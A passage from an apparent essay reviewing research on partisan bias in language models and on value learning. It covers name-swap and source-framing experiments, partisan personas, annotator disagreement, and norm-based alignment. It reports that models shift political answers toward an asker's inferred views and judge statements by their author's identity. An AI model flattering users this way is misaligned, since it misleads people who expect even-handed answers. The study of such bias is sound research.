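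No published study has described the same law to a model twice, changed only the party of its sponsors, and asked why they backed it. The closest experiments swap names but don't test how models explain motives. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 5,600 pairs of prompts about imaginary violations of international law, with the aggressor and the victim swapped within each pair. Another model scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for how unevenly they treated the two countries.

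All seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or tension than about fictional or uncontested ones, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Their answers differed most in how they framed the act, followed by how they assigned responsibility. However, most of the unevenness was ordinary inconsistency. Rewording the first line of a prompt about countries in conflict or tension, without exchanging the countries, produced an average unevenness score of 2.5, compared with 3.8 for exchanging them.

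Knowing who wrote a statement can, in some cases, greatly change how a model judges it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements. With the source hidden, average agreement was above 90%. In one example, the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when told that "a person" had written it, and at 0% when told that "a person from China" had. It explained that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, so it was judging what the author ought to believe instead of the text. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) found that party names changed models' labels for identical Austrian political statements, even when the names were of moderate parties that had not affected human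 coders.

A model's answer can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models on 30 strongly partisan survey questions. Describing the asker as a student, a retiree or an ordinary American changed the answers little. Cues that the asker was conservative moved the answers away from Democrats' typical ones, and this shift was roughly 13 times as large as the largest change from the other descriptions. If models' explanations of motives shift in the same way, a Democrat and a Republican who each ask the "neutral" outsider about the food aid law may both hear that they were right.

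### Models that play partisans

Developers could instead give a model a partisan role and use it to estimate what each side would say. Kang, Moon and colleagues tested this in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) against three published surveys of American partisans. In one survey, people compared the parties on traits such as morality and intelligence, and members of a party rated it about 1.6 points better than members of the other party did. The model Mistral-Small produced a gap of about 0.1 when given short demographic profiles in question-and-answer form, and about 1 when given long invented life stories.

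Personas based on GPT-4o came closer to the human gap, at 1.3 to 1.5, but their answers varied too little within each party. The gap was more than 3.6 times the typical spread within a party, compared with about 2.2 times among people. Someone who studied only these personas would think that nearly all members of a party see their opponents the same way.

The personas were less accurate at reproducing what each party believes the other thinks. Real partisans exaggerate how extreme the other party's ratings are. When Kang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 short profiles, the personas underestimated it instead. With life stories, they exaggerated it, but by only 0.14 standard deviations for one party and 0.59 for the other, compared with about 0.76 for both among people. This matters for value learning because a persona that misjudges how its opponents see it would also be a poor guide to how a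 real partisan explains opponents' behaviour.

Other studies also find in-group bias in models. In Hou, Daumé and Rudinger's *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025), models assigned a race, nationality or religion predicted stronger emotions for people who shared it. Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, showed 791 personas the same posts under the names of three Spanish party leaders. Left-wing personas marked posts down least under the Socialist leader's name, and right-wing personas did so under the conservative leader's. The personas' order of preference also matched opinion polls from before the model's mid-2024 knowledge cutoff better than recent ones. By contrast, *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that models without an assigned persona did not appear to reason towards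 a preferred conclusion as people do.

Models can imitate partisan hostility and favouritism, though unevenly. Whether they reproduce the motive attribution asymmetry is unknown, because no study has asked models with partisan personas the questions about love and hate that Waytz and colleagues used. The experiment would be inexpensive, and the human answers are already available for comparison. A close match would show that the model had learned how partisans talk about each other, but it would not be evidence of what either party wants.

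### Keeping both answers

Some researchers would rather preserve disagreement than resolve it. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* considers three ways to deal with annotators' politics: adjusting labels for the annotator's identity, weighting them to match the population, or modelling each subgroup separately. Adjusting labels requires a standard to adjust them towards, and weighting still produces an average, though a better-defined one. Modelling the subgroups would give the food aid law two entries, 15% hostile according to Republicans and 80% according to Democrats.

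Keeping the entries separate preserves evidence that an average would partly hide. If half of the Republicans had called the law hostile, for example, that would be the strongest clue available. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) describes a growing case for storing each rater's own label, and studies raters who also predict how other groups would judge. Developers could use such predictions to find out whether Democrats know the Republicans' explanation of the law and reject it, or have never heard it.

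But party is a crude way to divide people. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), on slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, predicts low agreement even within a community and argues against relying on simple divisions between insiders and outsiders. A more serious limitation is that the machine still has to act. It can tell a voter that the parties disagree, but it can't serve the legislators' wishes by suggesting both childcare and longer forms to them.

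Annotators might also talk to one another before they answer. In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), people with different viewpoints develop a shared understanding of the labels. Discussion could reveal that two people mean different things by "hostile". But some people could also agree only because more confident annotators wore them down, and the developers would lose the record of what each person first thought.

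### Agreeing on rules instead of motives

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the aim of satisfying inferred preferences, whether one person's or everyone's combined. They argue that people construct preferences from their values, reasons and social norms, so preferences are evidence of what matters but a poor target. An AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. On their account, much current training already works this way, because annotators who judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless are applying a standard rather than reporting what they personally want.

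For the food aid law, a suitable standard might require an assistant to report the sponsors' stated reasons, the critics' explanation and the evidence for each, and to assert a motive only when the record supports it. Republicans and Democrats could both accept this standard while disagreeing completely about the legislators' motives. Each party would give up the chance to have the machine endorse its own view, in return for knowing that the machine wouldn't endorse the other party's view either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms far more easily than on how to rank all outcomes or weigh everyone's preferences. That seems plausible here, since courts and newspapers have long worked under similar rules.

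They also doubt that a majority should settle questions of harm, because most annotators may be insensitive to some kinds of abuse. They suggest giving more weight to the people a harm would affect most, who often know more about it. For the food aid law, that could mean listening to recipients about how it affects them. Recipients know whether the forms got longer, but they are no better placed than anyone else to know why.

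The approach leaves the original question unanswered. A voter who wants to know whether to trust the legislators gets only a fair summary of the dispute. A machine that has to carry out the law gets rules about what it may do, but little guidance on what the legislators would want in cases the rules don't cover.

Beliefs about motives can also affect the negotiation. Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues found that people who think the other side wants the harm its policies cause are less willing to make deals, and they might be just as unwilling to agree on rules for a machine. When people don't reach an actual agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that they *would* agree to. But somebody has to judge what each side wants and would accept, and partisans are likely to disagree about that too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest letting each group run its own system where this does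 little harm to others, but two systems with opposite ideas of a food aid programme's purpose can't both run it.

Some of the norms refer to intent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant might refuse when someone asks it to harm others directly, and might try to dissuade someone who wishes harm out of anger. Suppose a user asks for a list of local donors to the other party. He may want to invite them to a debate or to frighten them, and the request looks the same in both cases. A rule against releasing such lists would spare the assistant from guessing, but it would also stop a user who was organising a debate. Any rule that allows for good reasons requires the assistant to judge the user's motives, and the people who train it to do so will have party loyalties too.
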